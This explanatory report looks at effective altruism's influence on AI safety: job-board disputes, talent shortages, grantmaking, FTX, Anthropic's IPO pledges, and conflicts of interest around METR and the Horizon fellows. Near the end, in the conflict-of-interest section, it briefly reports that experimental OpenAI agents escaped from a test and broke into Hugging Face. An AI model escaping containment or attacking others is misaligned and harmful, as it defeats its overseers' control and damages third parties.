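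The argument became much sharper in 2024. In May, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned and said that safety had come second to products. Journalists then revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. In July, Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board, a public list of vacancies it considers promising. He argued that OpenAI had shown it couldn't be trusted, and that job-seekers would take a listing as a recommendation despite any disclaimer.

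Conor Barnes, who ran the board, agreed with much of the criticism and had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, but he kept some of its listings. He replied that the board recommends opportunities, and that an organisation whose mission he disagrees with can still offer a useful job. After the news in May, he had narrowed the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small part of what the company was advertising.

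Arnold was right that a link from a trusted adviser influences readers, since most use the board because they can't vet employers themselves. Barnes was also right to distinguish between jobs. Thieves who copy a powerful model can use it without the company's safeguards, so a good security engineer can reduce the danger without making the next model more capable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a recent analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board required security skills. The distinction is harder to draw for research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

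People on both sides also tend to argue that if one person turns down a job, somebody else will take it. This makes joining a company look less harmful, but also less useful by the same amount. A safety researcher adds only the difference between their work and that of the person who would otherwise have had the job. That difference may be large if the researcher would speak up when a colleague wouldn't, and close to nothing if their main qualification is a good degree.

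The disagreement now affects how people judge recruitment. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter expected recent recruitment to send few new employees to the AI companies, and called that "a plus not a minus". The 2023 survey, by contrast, counted company staff among the people with valuable careers. So two people could look at the same alumni list and disagree about whether a programme had done good or harm.

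### Too many researchers?

Clay (2025) makes a different complaint in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*. He argues that nearly all the ways into the field select for research ability, although the field's leaders agree that other roles are more neglected. After finishing a selective fellowship for people about to start university, he expected the next stage to follow, but he spent six months "floundering" and applied to one fellowship after another without success.

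Clay thinks the imbalance sustains itself. Employers want evidence that a candidate really cares about AI risk, and a research fellowship provides it, so former researchers have an advantage even for jobs in management or advocacy. Younger people notice who gets hired and aim for research as well.

He supports the argument with the 2024 survey of leaders at the Meta Coordination Forum. Rethink Priorities asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy came top with an average of 6.8, and the leaders also rated management, knowledge of government and media experience highly. They rated many technical skills lower, and philosophical training came last with 3.0. But the question was about the whole effective altruism movement, and some of the guests worked in communications, so the answers alone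 can't show what AI safety organisations need.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a more detailed picture, although its author had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on what MATS had published. The evidence differs from role to role:

| Role | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Junior researchers | Plenty of programmes and applicants |
| Senior researchers and research managers | Scarce, and needed to supervise the juniors |
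| Policy staff | Some signs of a shortage, but almost no public data on what employers want |
| Operations and training staff | Hundreds of applicants for many jobs, very few of whom employers consider suitable |
| Founders | No solid evidence of a shortage |

The complaint is therefore strongest for managers and other experienced staff. More fellowships for junior researchers could worsen that shortage, because each new researcher needs a supervisor. In their answers, the leaders typically valued a senior recruit four or five times as much as a junior one. A programme that persuaded one experienced manager to switch fields could reasonably cost as much as one that produced four new researchers.

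Employers may be causing part of the shortage. The review says almost no groups of people outside AI safety and effective altruism have experience of building a field. When one reader questioned this, the author answered that such people exist but are very hard to find. Another reader still found the claim astounding, and pointed to the environmental, labour and religious movements, where tens of thousands of people organise for a living. In the comments on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a reader says several people told them that candidates from other backgrounds seemed "too rigid and rule-bound". Employers who insist on both long experience and long acquaintance with AI safety will find hardly anyone, because the field was tiny ten years ago.

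### What is a career change worth?

Suppose a retreat costs $100,000, and eight of the people who attended it later move into AI safety. The organisers could report a cost of $12,500 per career change. But suppose six of the eight would have made the move anyway. The retreat then added two careers, and each cost $50,000:

$100,000 ÷ (8 − 6) = $50,000

If seven of the eight would have moved anyway, the cost rises to $100,000 for each move the retreat caused, and if all eight would have, the retreat achieved nothing by this measure. The organisers know that eight people moved, but they can only guess how many would have done so without the retreat.

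Funders may still pay for such a retreat, because leaders value new people highly. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked guests at the Meta Coordination Forum how much money the community would have to receive to benefit as much as it would if someone with the potential of a typical junior employee at their organisation joined. The average answer was $2,037,500, and for a senior employee it was $7,308,333.

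If a junior recruit is worth $2,037,500, the $100,000 retreat would break even with about a 5% chance of adding one. Rethink Priorities made a similar calculation, in which a 10% chance of recruiting such a person each year might seem to justify a project budget of $200,000. It cautioned that this doesn't necessarily follow, because a funder should also consider the risk and what else the money could do.

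The same leaders gave far lower figures when asked about hiring. On average, they valued filling a junior job at $272,222 compared with leaving it empty, and having their first choice instead of their second at $88,737. These answers are about the value to one employer, while the $2 million is about a whole career. Still, they show how much depends on what an extra person really adds:

| What one added person is worth | Value of the retreat's two added careers | Chance of adding one person needed to break even |
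|---|---|---|
| $2,037,500 (a new member of the community) | $4,075,000 | 5% |
| $272,222 (a job that would have stayed empty) | $544,444 | 37% |
| $88,737 (a better candidate than the runner-up) | $177,474 | More than 100% |

In the last row, a retreat would lose money even if it had certainly added one person. In the first row, the retreat is worth far more than it cost whether two of the eight people moved because of it or all eight did, so a funder who believes the $2 million figure has little financial reason to pay for a good evaluation.

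A reader of the survey thought the figures couldn't all be right. On the averages above, one junior recruit is worth as much as getting a first-choice hire instead of the second choice 23 times, which would take 69 years at three years per job. David Moss, one of the survey's authors, answered that the better comparison was with leaving a job empty, which gives a typical ratio of about five. People might reasonably hold five jobs, or become much more valuable after the first. The reader replied that most employers would hire somebody else, and that the leaders were overrating new people compared with money. The objection that employers would hire somebody else is strongest for roles that attract hundreds of good applicants, and matters less for senior roles that stay empty for months.

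Several respondents doubted their own answers. They told Rethink Priorities that the questions about the value of a hire were particularly hard to understand, and one wrote afterwards that it is difficult to come up with such numbers in minutes. Individual answers typically ranged over two or three orders of magnitude, so a few very high ones can produce most of the average. If nine people say $200,000 and one says $20 million, the average is almost $2.2 million.

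Earlier surveys worded the question differently and also got very high values, so confusion probably isn't the whole explanation. Moss guessed that if the figures are misleading, the more likely reason is that respondents wanted to give an answer that sounds good. Many respondents also ran organisations that recruit people, and a high value for recruits makes that work look worthwhile. The question was also about joining the effective altruism community, so the answers aren't specific to AI safety. If the $2 million figure is ten times too high, the retreat needs roughly an even chance of adding one person to justify its cost, and the organisers would have to know much more about the six who might have come anyway.

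## How does community opinion reach funders, and where does the money go?

A few very rich people pay for most AI safety work, but they usually leave the choice of grants to grantmakers, many of whom belong to the same community as the applicants. An opinion that becomes popular on the EA Forum or in a shared office can therefore affect grants without anyone having to persuade the donors.

### Who chooses the grants?

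In its May 2026 recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, describes three ways it finds AI grants. Its staff assess proposals, renew grants to organisations they already fund, and look for founders to start organisations they think should exist. They were putting more effort into finding founders because they expected transformative AI sooner and had received no good applications for many of the gaps they saw. To make time for this, they closed a public call for proposals. The change probably favours people who already have a reputation in the community, because staff approach founders they have heard of, whereas anybody can answer a public call.

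A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. One of its team leaders said in an online comment that the generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university, citing four hires as examples. A reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are a tiny sample, but Harvard and Oxford also have two of the student groups that did best in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey.

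There is no public count of grants that began with a meeting at a conference or a friend's reference, though either could plausibly lead to one. One commenter under the post had messaged a couple of people to ask whether it was worth applying for a grantmaking job and had heard nothing back. Someone who had met the same people at EA Global might have got an answer.

Personal impressions matter more when fewer people check a decision. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity work explains in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after its first conversation about the idea. Tsimerman has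 a Fields Medal, so he hardly needed a friend in the community to vouch for him, but a recent graduate might need that.

Some funders also use *regranting*, giving several people their own budgets to grant as they see fit. Manifund, an online platform where every grant is public, works this way. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest based mostly on public information, Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000. A regrantor can take only days to fund a project that a large funder would never have looked at. But regrantors can't investigate hundreds of strangers, so they are likely to rely heavily on people they know.

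### A grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds mainly for Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who debated Karnofsky in 2011. It appoints a panel of *recommenders* and combines their opinions with software. It calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process". A round works roughly like this:

1. An organisation fills in an application, which also requests a *speculation grant*, an early grant made outside the main round. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who get one.
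2. Each recommender states how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be, and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall.
3. The recommenders vote on what to discuss, talk it over and revise their figures until the last meeting ends.
4. The funder decides how much money to entrust to each recommender's judgement, again with figures that can fall as the amount rises.
5. The software simulates how the money would be spent. In at least one round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also let funders adjust the final amounts.

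Averaging the recommenders' scores would be simpler but would produce different grants. Suppose six recommenders have $100,000 each. One gives charity A nine points out of ten and the other five give it none, while all six give charity B five points. B has the higher average, 5 to 1.5, so averaging would give it all $600,000. If each recommender instead spends their own share on their favourite, B gets $500,000 and A gets $100,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) confirms that the results favoured projects that at least one recommender was excited about over those that everybody agreed on.

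An unpopular project can therefore get money if one panel member champions it, which is some protection against groupthink, but funding also depends heavily on who is on the panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists recommenders including Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours and two bloggers widely read in the community, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Mowshowitz again, along with others including MIRI's two leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous.

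Tallinn also listens to people beyond the movement's usual voices. Both rounds had separate tracks for fairness and freedom, and the fairness track included Irene Solaiman, who is better known for her work on AI's effects on society. But the recommenders choose within limits he sets by publishing his own priorities, which according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI.

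The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists a total of $34.92 million for that year's round. An EA Forum user sorted the 89 recommended organisations by cause and estimated that 86% of the money went to AI, based on a slightly lower total of $34.33 million. The share could range from 82% to 89%, depending on how one counts organisations that do several kinds of work. The user thought earlier rounds had supported a wider range of causes, including work on nuclear war.

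### When funders train their future grantees

Scott Alexander, who has been a temporary grantmaker for Tallinn, commented on Coefficient Giving's recruitment post to ask why it needed so many more staff. He said he could name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each make good use of another $10 million. The team leader replied that some organisations want to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving, others could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and others were waiting for a grantmaker to have time. The leader added that the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders.

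The founders often come from training programmes that the same funder supports. Kairos (2026), a two-year-old organisation that supports university AI safety groups and runs research training, announced that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* lists an earlier grant of $886,285, from October 2024. Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time of the announcement, and planned to reach 18 by the end of the year.

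It had also taken over the Global Challenges Project's workshops, which it now considers among the most effective ways to get people who already know about AI safety to start working on it full-time. The funding can then come full circle:

- Coefficient Giving pays for groups, workshops and courses.
- Participants join AI safety organisations, many of which Coefficient Giving also funds, or start new ones and apply for grants.
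- Some become grantmakers and assess the next applicants, including the programmes that trained them.

The training charity BlueDot receives money from Coefficient Giving and in 2026 began making its own grants to people and projects in AI safety, so the same organisation can now both train people and fund them. Kairos is building a shared database of programme participants and job applicants, who can see their own profiles and opt out. If it works, employers will find it easier to hire people from the participating programmes, but they may be less likely to notice people who came to AI safety another way.

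Kairos found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for them, checked each one by hand and left out employers it didn't consider committed to the mission. It believes it was the main cause in a large fraction of cases, partly because many of these people had been in no other programme. This is better evidence than a list of alumni, but it relies on Kairos's own judgement.

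The leaders' figures for the value of a junior recruit suggest what $50 million would have to achieve. At $2,037,500 each, Kairos would need to add about 25 people to the field in two years, and at $272,222 each, about 184. The 80 people it found, even if it caused every one of those moves, lie between the two. (Part of the money is for starting organisations, which this comparison ignores.)

This loop could distort people's choices. Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping" the strategy behind its new plans. A funder that sees the whole field may well improve a young organisation's plans, but if both then tell a newcomer that the field's main shortage is of generalists, those opinions are not independent. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, recognises the danger and warns in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) against believing that a funder has all the answers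 and treating grantees almost like subcontractors.

There is little direct evidence that grants go to worse projects as a result. Leaders have said that their organisations defer to Open Philanthropy to some extent, but that influence could be good or bad. An EA Forum user who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes found that none had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving may have better private information. If it doesn't, its grantmakers have to judge the programmes partly by their alumni, and some of those grantmakers may be alumni themselves.

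Senior doctors also train junior ones and later review their research proposals, without anybody taking this alone as proof of bias. What helps is a test that the people in the loop don't control. MATS began as a side project by students at Stanford, with a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 and a first cohort of five. It now takes around 100 people at a time. Berger points out that its alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. Those employers spend their own money on salaries, so they provide some outside evidence that the training is worth having. (Berger also discloses that his wife works at MATS.)

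### How much money goes to AI safety?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because he would rather build up organisations that could use more money later.

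Technical research was the fastest-growing part of the 2025 total, rising from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million. It grew largely because of a public call for proposals, which gave applicants without connections a route to funding that year. The biggest recent grants went to established figures. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved over $70 million for two years at Redwood Research and $68 million for three years at Epoch AI. These are commitments, so a grant approved in 2026 may pay salaries in 2028.

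Estimates for the other funders are rougher:

| Funder | AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million to $400 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20 million to $40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
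| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

The higher Coefficient Giving figure for 2025 and most of the others come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which warns that its figures are often best guesses and count some money twice. Longview's 2026 figure, for example, is based on the assumption that the second half of the year matches the first. If the bulletin's figures are right, Coefficient Giving's share of the total from all the listed funders falls from just over 70% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. The field would then depend less on Coefficient Giving, even though Coefficient Giving would be giving more than ever.

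The Long-Term Future Fund is small by comparison, paying out about $3 million a year by the bulletin's guess. It gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, enough for someone to spend six months finding out whether they are good at research. The Centre for Effective Altruism has taken over EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, and the changes come with warnings of delays. The fund used to pay out more, but it hasn't published a payout report for a long time, so its recent spending is uncertain.

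### Why public databases miss recent AI grants

In 2025 an EA Forum user added up grants from public databases to get newer figures on the movement's funding than those in a well-known 2022 post. They found that funding had declined steadily since 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, longtermist grants fell 13%, global health grants 9% and animal welfare grants 23%. They estimated 2025 by doubling GiveWell's grants from the first half of the year.

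Readers soon pointed out that GiveWell expected to give about $155 million more that year than estimated, and that Open Philanthropy's database appeared to be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. When the user used better figures and included more funders, the overall decline disappeared, and they withdrew the conclusion.

The databases undercount funding because funders publish grants months after approving them, and never publish some. With a six-month delay, half of a year's grants are still unpublished when the year ends if spending is steady, and more than half if it is rising. The undercount is therefore larger for AI, where spending is rising, than for causes with stable budgets. The databases also leave out much of the money that private donors give on an adviser's recommendation. Somebody who looked only at published grants could easily think that AI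 funding had stalled in a year when it doubled.

### Global health still gets about half

AI makes up a larger share of the movement's conversation than of its giving. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, tracked about $2 billion that more than 70 organisations directed to charities in 2025, up from $1.2 billion the year before. Roughly half went to global health and 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Animal welfare got about 10% and climate change 5%.

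Only part of this reflects what effective altruists want. Many GiveWell donors may never have heard of the movement, and GiveWell's total doubled in 2025, when governments cut foreign aid. Still, the movement's leaders, when surveyed in 2024, would have given 45% of resources to longtermist causes and 23% to near-term human ones, almost the reverse of where the money went a year later.

The 30% for catastrophic risks comes mostly from one organisation, Coefficient Giving, which spent about half of its roughly $1 billion on them. Among the other funders Moore counted, the share for catastrophic risks fell from around 20% to around 10%. The total for AI can therefore rise quickly when a few people at Coefficient Giving become more worried, even if no other donor does.

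Coefficient Giving has kept funding malaria work alongside its AI grants. It set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and WFTV reports that in July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. Berger says in his letter that Coefficient Giving still faces some decisions in which more money for one cause means less for another, though nearly every part of the organisation had a bigger budget for 2026.

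### What the collapse of FTX showed

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, with Nick Beckstead in charge. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It held an open call for applications, made grants that its staff arranged themselves, and gave more than 100 other people budgets for regranting. By the end of June it had committed $132 million. Effective altruists had spent years looking for donors, and now they had trouble thinking of enough ways to spend the money.

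FTX went bankrupt that November. The Future Fund's whole team resigned and said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. People who had left jobs or hired staff because they had been promised grants had to find other money, and those who had already been paid might have to return it. Effective Ventures, the charity that had bought Wytham Abbey, later repaid all of the roughly $26.8 million it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

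In December 2022 the New York Times counted more than $530 million in AI-related grants and investments by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues. Around $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic shares, which the bankruptcy estate later sold. The AI grants came to perhaps $30 million. The Future Fund also made grants to other causes.

On McAleese's rough counts, the AI safety field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025 despite the sudden collapse of FTX, a large donor, which suggests that the field did not depend on FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it reconsidered its standards, then resumed giving. Other funders took on some of the projects that had lost FTX funding. No one can say how many people gave up on a career because their grant never arrived.

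It was a fairly mild test, though, because Bankman-Fried had been giving on that scale for less than a year, and few organisations relied on him for most of their budget. He was also only the second-largest donor, and the largest was still giving. By one estimate, Open Philanthropy provided 63% of the funding for building the effective altruism movement from 2012 to mid-2023, and the Future Fund about 15%. Losing Coefficient Giving in 2025 would have removed roughly 70% of the money for AI safety, and nobody else could have replaced it quickly.

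### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Eight months earlier, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had estimated the same pledges at $37.8 billion, about a third as much, and none of the money was given away in between.

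Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that, according to the company's own listing documents, the founders' pledges aren't legally binding. The company and its staff have made other promises too. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* passes on TechCrunch's estimates, which use a share price of about $95:

| Promise | Estimated value | What it depends on |
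|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $80 billion | How the fund decides to use them |
| Shares that staff have pledged | $23 billion | Staff keeping their word |
| Shares that Anthropic adds to staff donations | $53 billion | Staff making those donations |

Anthropic matches share donations three to one for long-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. The three estimates total $156 billion, but this may count some shares twice because the founders, who account for $112 billion of it, may also have used the matching scheme.

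All of these figures depend on the share price, which had fallen below the offer price within a week, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. At $83 a share instead of $95, the $156 billion becomes about $136 billion.

The money actually committed is far smaller. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. Anthropic has also given San Francisco $50 million outside the fund. Neither is for the causes effective altruists usually support.

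### When can staff sell?

Most Anthropic employees can't turn their shares into donations yet. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they may sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that they need a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling.

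An employee with 100,000 shares could have sold 10,000 of them on the first day at $83 each, for $830,000 before tax, and could sell 35,000 more after the results. She would have to wait for a plan to sell the other 55,000, and nobody knows what they will be worth by then.

WFTV reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. This fits the schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which draws on the prospectus from before Anthropic enlarged the offering. The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is sooner, so by mid-May 2027 at the latest. Some staff could raise cash earlier, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026.

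A donation may also take a long time to reach a charity. Employees can put shares into a *donor-advised fund*, an account whose money must eventually go to charity. They can claim the tax deduction straight away and decide years later which charities get the money. So a report that staff have "donated" $10 billion could be true in a year when charities received very little of it.

### Who might receive the money?

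TechCrunch's interviews suggested that Anthropic staff will give much of their money to AI safety and to organisations associated with effective altruism. Their social ties to the movement make this plausible. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for the February 2026 conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Three of the Anthropic employees were recruiters, so not all of them were there to think about giving.

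Takvim reports that in recent months some employees invited charity representatives to the company's San Francisco offices to help them decide how to give. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press (via WFTV) that he had connected with a couple of employees, but he thought it might matter more to know the advisers who help donors plan. An adviser trusted by twenty new millionaires could have as much influence as a foundation grantmaker, with less scrutiny.

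The movement can't count on all of this money. Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 60 current and former employees have taken Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. Even if all of them still worked there, they would be only about 1% of the 5,300 staff, though they may own a much larger proportion of the staff's shares. Animal welfare is also popular among employees. And the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder will donate to the Trump Accounts savings programme for children, which is very different from anything 80,000 Hours recommends.

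### How charities and donors are preparing

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, argued on the EA Forum that if a lot of money was about to reach the charities he cared about, his own donations would do more good before it arrived than after.

The reasoning follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the value of an extra dollar to a field is inversely proportional to what the field already receives. If its budget goes from $1 billion to $4 billion, a dollar given afterwards does a quarter as much good as one given before. Even if the chance of that increase is only 50%, and the budget otherwise stays the same, waiting still looks worse:

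0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625

On these assumptions, a donor who waits expects to achieve 62.5% as much as one who gives now. The result would change if waiting helped the donor find a much better charity, or if the field's funding fell.

Coefficient Giving reasons similarly. It expects more philanthropic money but doesn't know how much or when. It also believes that resources today are worth more than the same resources in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It is therefore building up the field partly so that later donors have something good to fund. Its team for working with other donors grew from two people to ten in 2025, and it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

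Charities face a harder decision than donors do. Kaufman's early donation will still have done some good if the new money never comes, but a charity that doubles its staff in expectation of that money may have to dismiss people, as some organisations did after FTX. The comparison with FTX is imperfect, because Anthropic has real products and revenue, and Kaufman told Transformer that donations from legitimately earned shares wouldn't be clawed back even if the whole industry collapsed. But a falling share price can make a charity run out of money as fast as a fraud can.

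More donors don't remove that risk if their wealth depends on the same industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's staff own shares in Anthropic, so a slump in AI shares would hit several of the field's new funders at once. It could also weaken the companies whose work the field is worried about, which might make some of the spending less urgent, but organisations would still have to pay their staff.

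The charities preparing most sensibly for new donations are doing things that would be useful even if the money never came. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has secured investment for a supply chain that can provide many more phones, at about $15 each. It will still have the phones if the donations don't come, and can reach more people quickly if they do. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving advised organisations to start investing in "high-integrity conduct" before the money attracts reporters. That costs very little, and the reason for it was already clear to people in the movement after Bankman-Fried.

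## Do ties to AI companies and advocacy groups undermine the community's warnings?

Many effective altruists think Anthropic could build something catastrophic, and many also hope its employees' shares will fund their work. Some people who fund, test or write about AI safety have relatives or former colleagues at the company, or have invested in it. These ties became a political issue in 2026, when allies of President Trump accused effective altruists of trying to hold back American AI. Other critics had long accused them of helping the companies that build it.

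### Who has ties to Anthropic?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy into AI, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and her brother Dario is chief executive. Transformer reports that Karnofsky led development of the safety policy Anthropic announced in February 2026. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Amanda Askell, who helps write the principles for Anthropic's model Claude, used to be married to William MacAskill. Curi and Caputo quote her as saying that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

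The two sides have also shared senior people. Vox reported in 2023 that Anthropic's four directors included Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants and had earlier led the Singularity Institute. Anthropic was also setting up a trust that would eventually choose three of the company's five directors. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, GiveWell's former managing director Neil Buddy Shah, and Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism. Trustees received modest pay and no shares. Anthropic also recruits at the movement's events, including one in San Francisco in February 2026.

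Dustin Moskovitz has the largest financial tie, having joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, citing Forbes, reports that he and Cari Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth as much as $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Their foundation, Good Ventures, listed assets of $10.1 billion in its latest available tax filing, which doesn't name Anthropic.

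Moskovitz says the shares bring him "no personal benefit", which answers a charge of greed. But a foundation with billions of dollars in one company can still give away more if the company does well, so even unselfish staff could dread news that would halve the share price.

### METR and the journalists

In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR, the non-profit that tests Anthropic's models. He suggested that this explained why METR's reviews were so positive. His post drew nearly five million views, and Protos reported the claim without checking it. That month Anthropic had announced an eight-week agreement to give METR access to its employees and internal transcripts.

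METR says it runs on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. It does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models for evaluations and other research. Its named donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It also gets money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it has some ties to the movement's funders. Coefficient Giving isn't named, but the list of donors ends with "many others".

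Bass's argument is therefore missing a link between Coefficient Giving and METR. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, also disputes an earlier step, saying the Anthropic shares didn't go to his organisation. Even a complete chain of payments wouldn't show that METR had softened a review.

METR's rule about donations from employees addresses a real danger, because a reviewer could otherwise refuse a company's money and still depend on its employees' donations. Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic's staff could become a major source of donations for the kind of non-profits that might review the company's safety claims.

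Coefficient Giving's role is much clearer in journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors don't control its reporting. Transformer's article on the family ties described above discloses this funding. It also reports a complaint by Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, that Coefficient Giving won't fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer printed this criticism of its main funder, which is some evidence for Tarbell's claim.

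### What does a conflict of interest prove?

A conflict of interest makes a statement less informative to anyone who can't check it. Suppose someone thinks an AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and an evaluator then calls it safe:

odds that it is safe = odds before the report × (chance of a "safe" report if it is safe ÷ chance of a "safe" report if it is dangerous)

An independent evaluator might call a safe model safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 30% of the time. The report then triples the odds, and the reader should be 75% confident that the model is safe. If an evaluator with money at stake would say "safe" 95% and 80% of the time, the reader should be only about 54% confident. The second report is nearly worthless, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to be dangerous. (The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them for METR.)

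Whether a financial interest undermines a warning also depends on what the person stands to gain. Somebody with Anthropic shares has a reason to welcome favourable reviews of Anthropic, but much less reason to pay for warnings that might lead governments to slow down the whole industry, unless the resulting rules would hurt Anthropic's competitors more.

Readers often don't need to trust the evaluator. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund, investigated the attack. A reader who distrusts both can still believe the attack happened, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed it themselves.

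### The Horizon fellows

The argument over effective altruists in government began in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created the year before. Open Philanthropy's records show a grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellows.

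The Senate majority leader's three lead senators on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence to develop advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, and $15.5 million that spring to the research organisation RAND. In the same month as one of the RAND grants, a RAND researcher circulated a licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the plan wasn't final.

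The criticism can be serious even if none of the fellows is dishonest. Few congressional staff understand AI, so an office with one expert will rely heavily on that person. If a donor with strong opinions about AI pays the expert, those opinions can influence a bill without anyone lobbying for them. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with close links to the donor. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thought fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funders have a policy interest.

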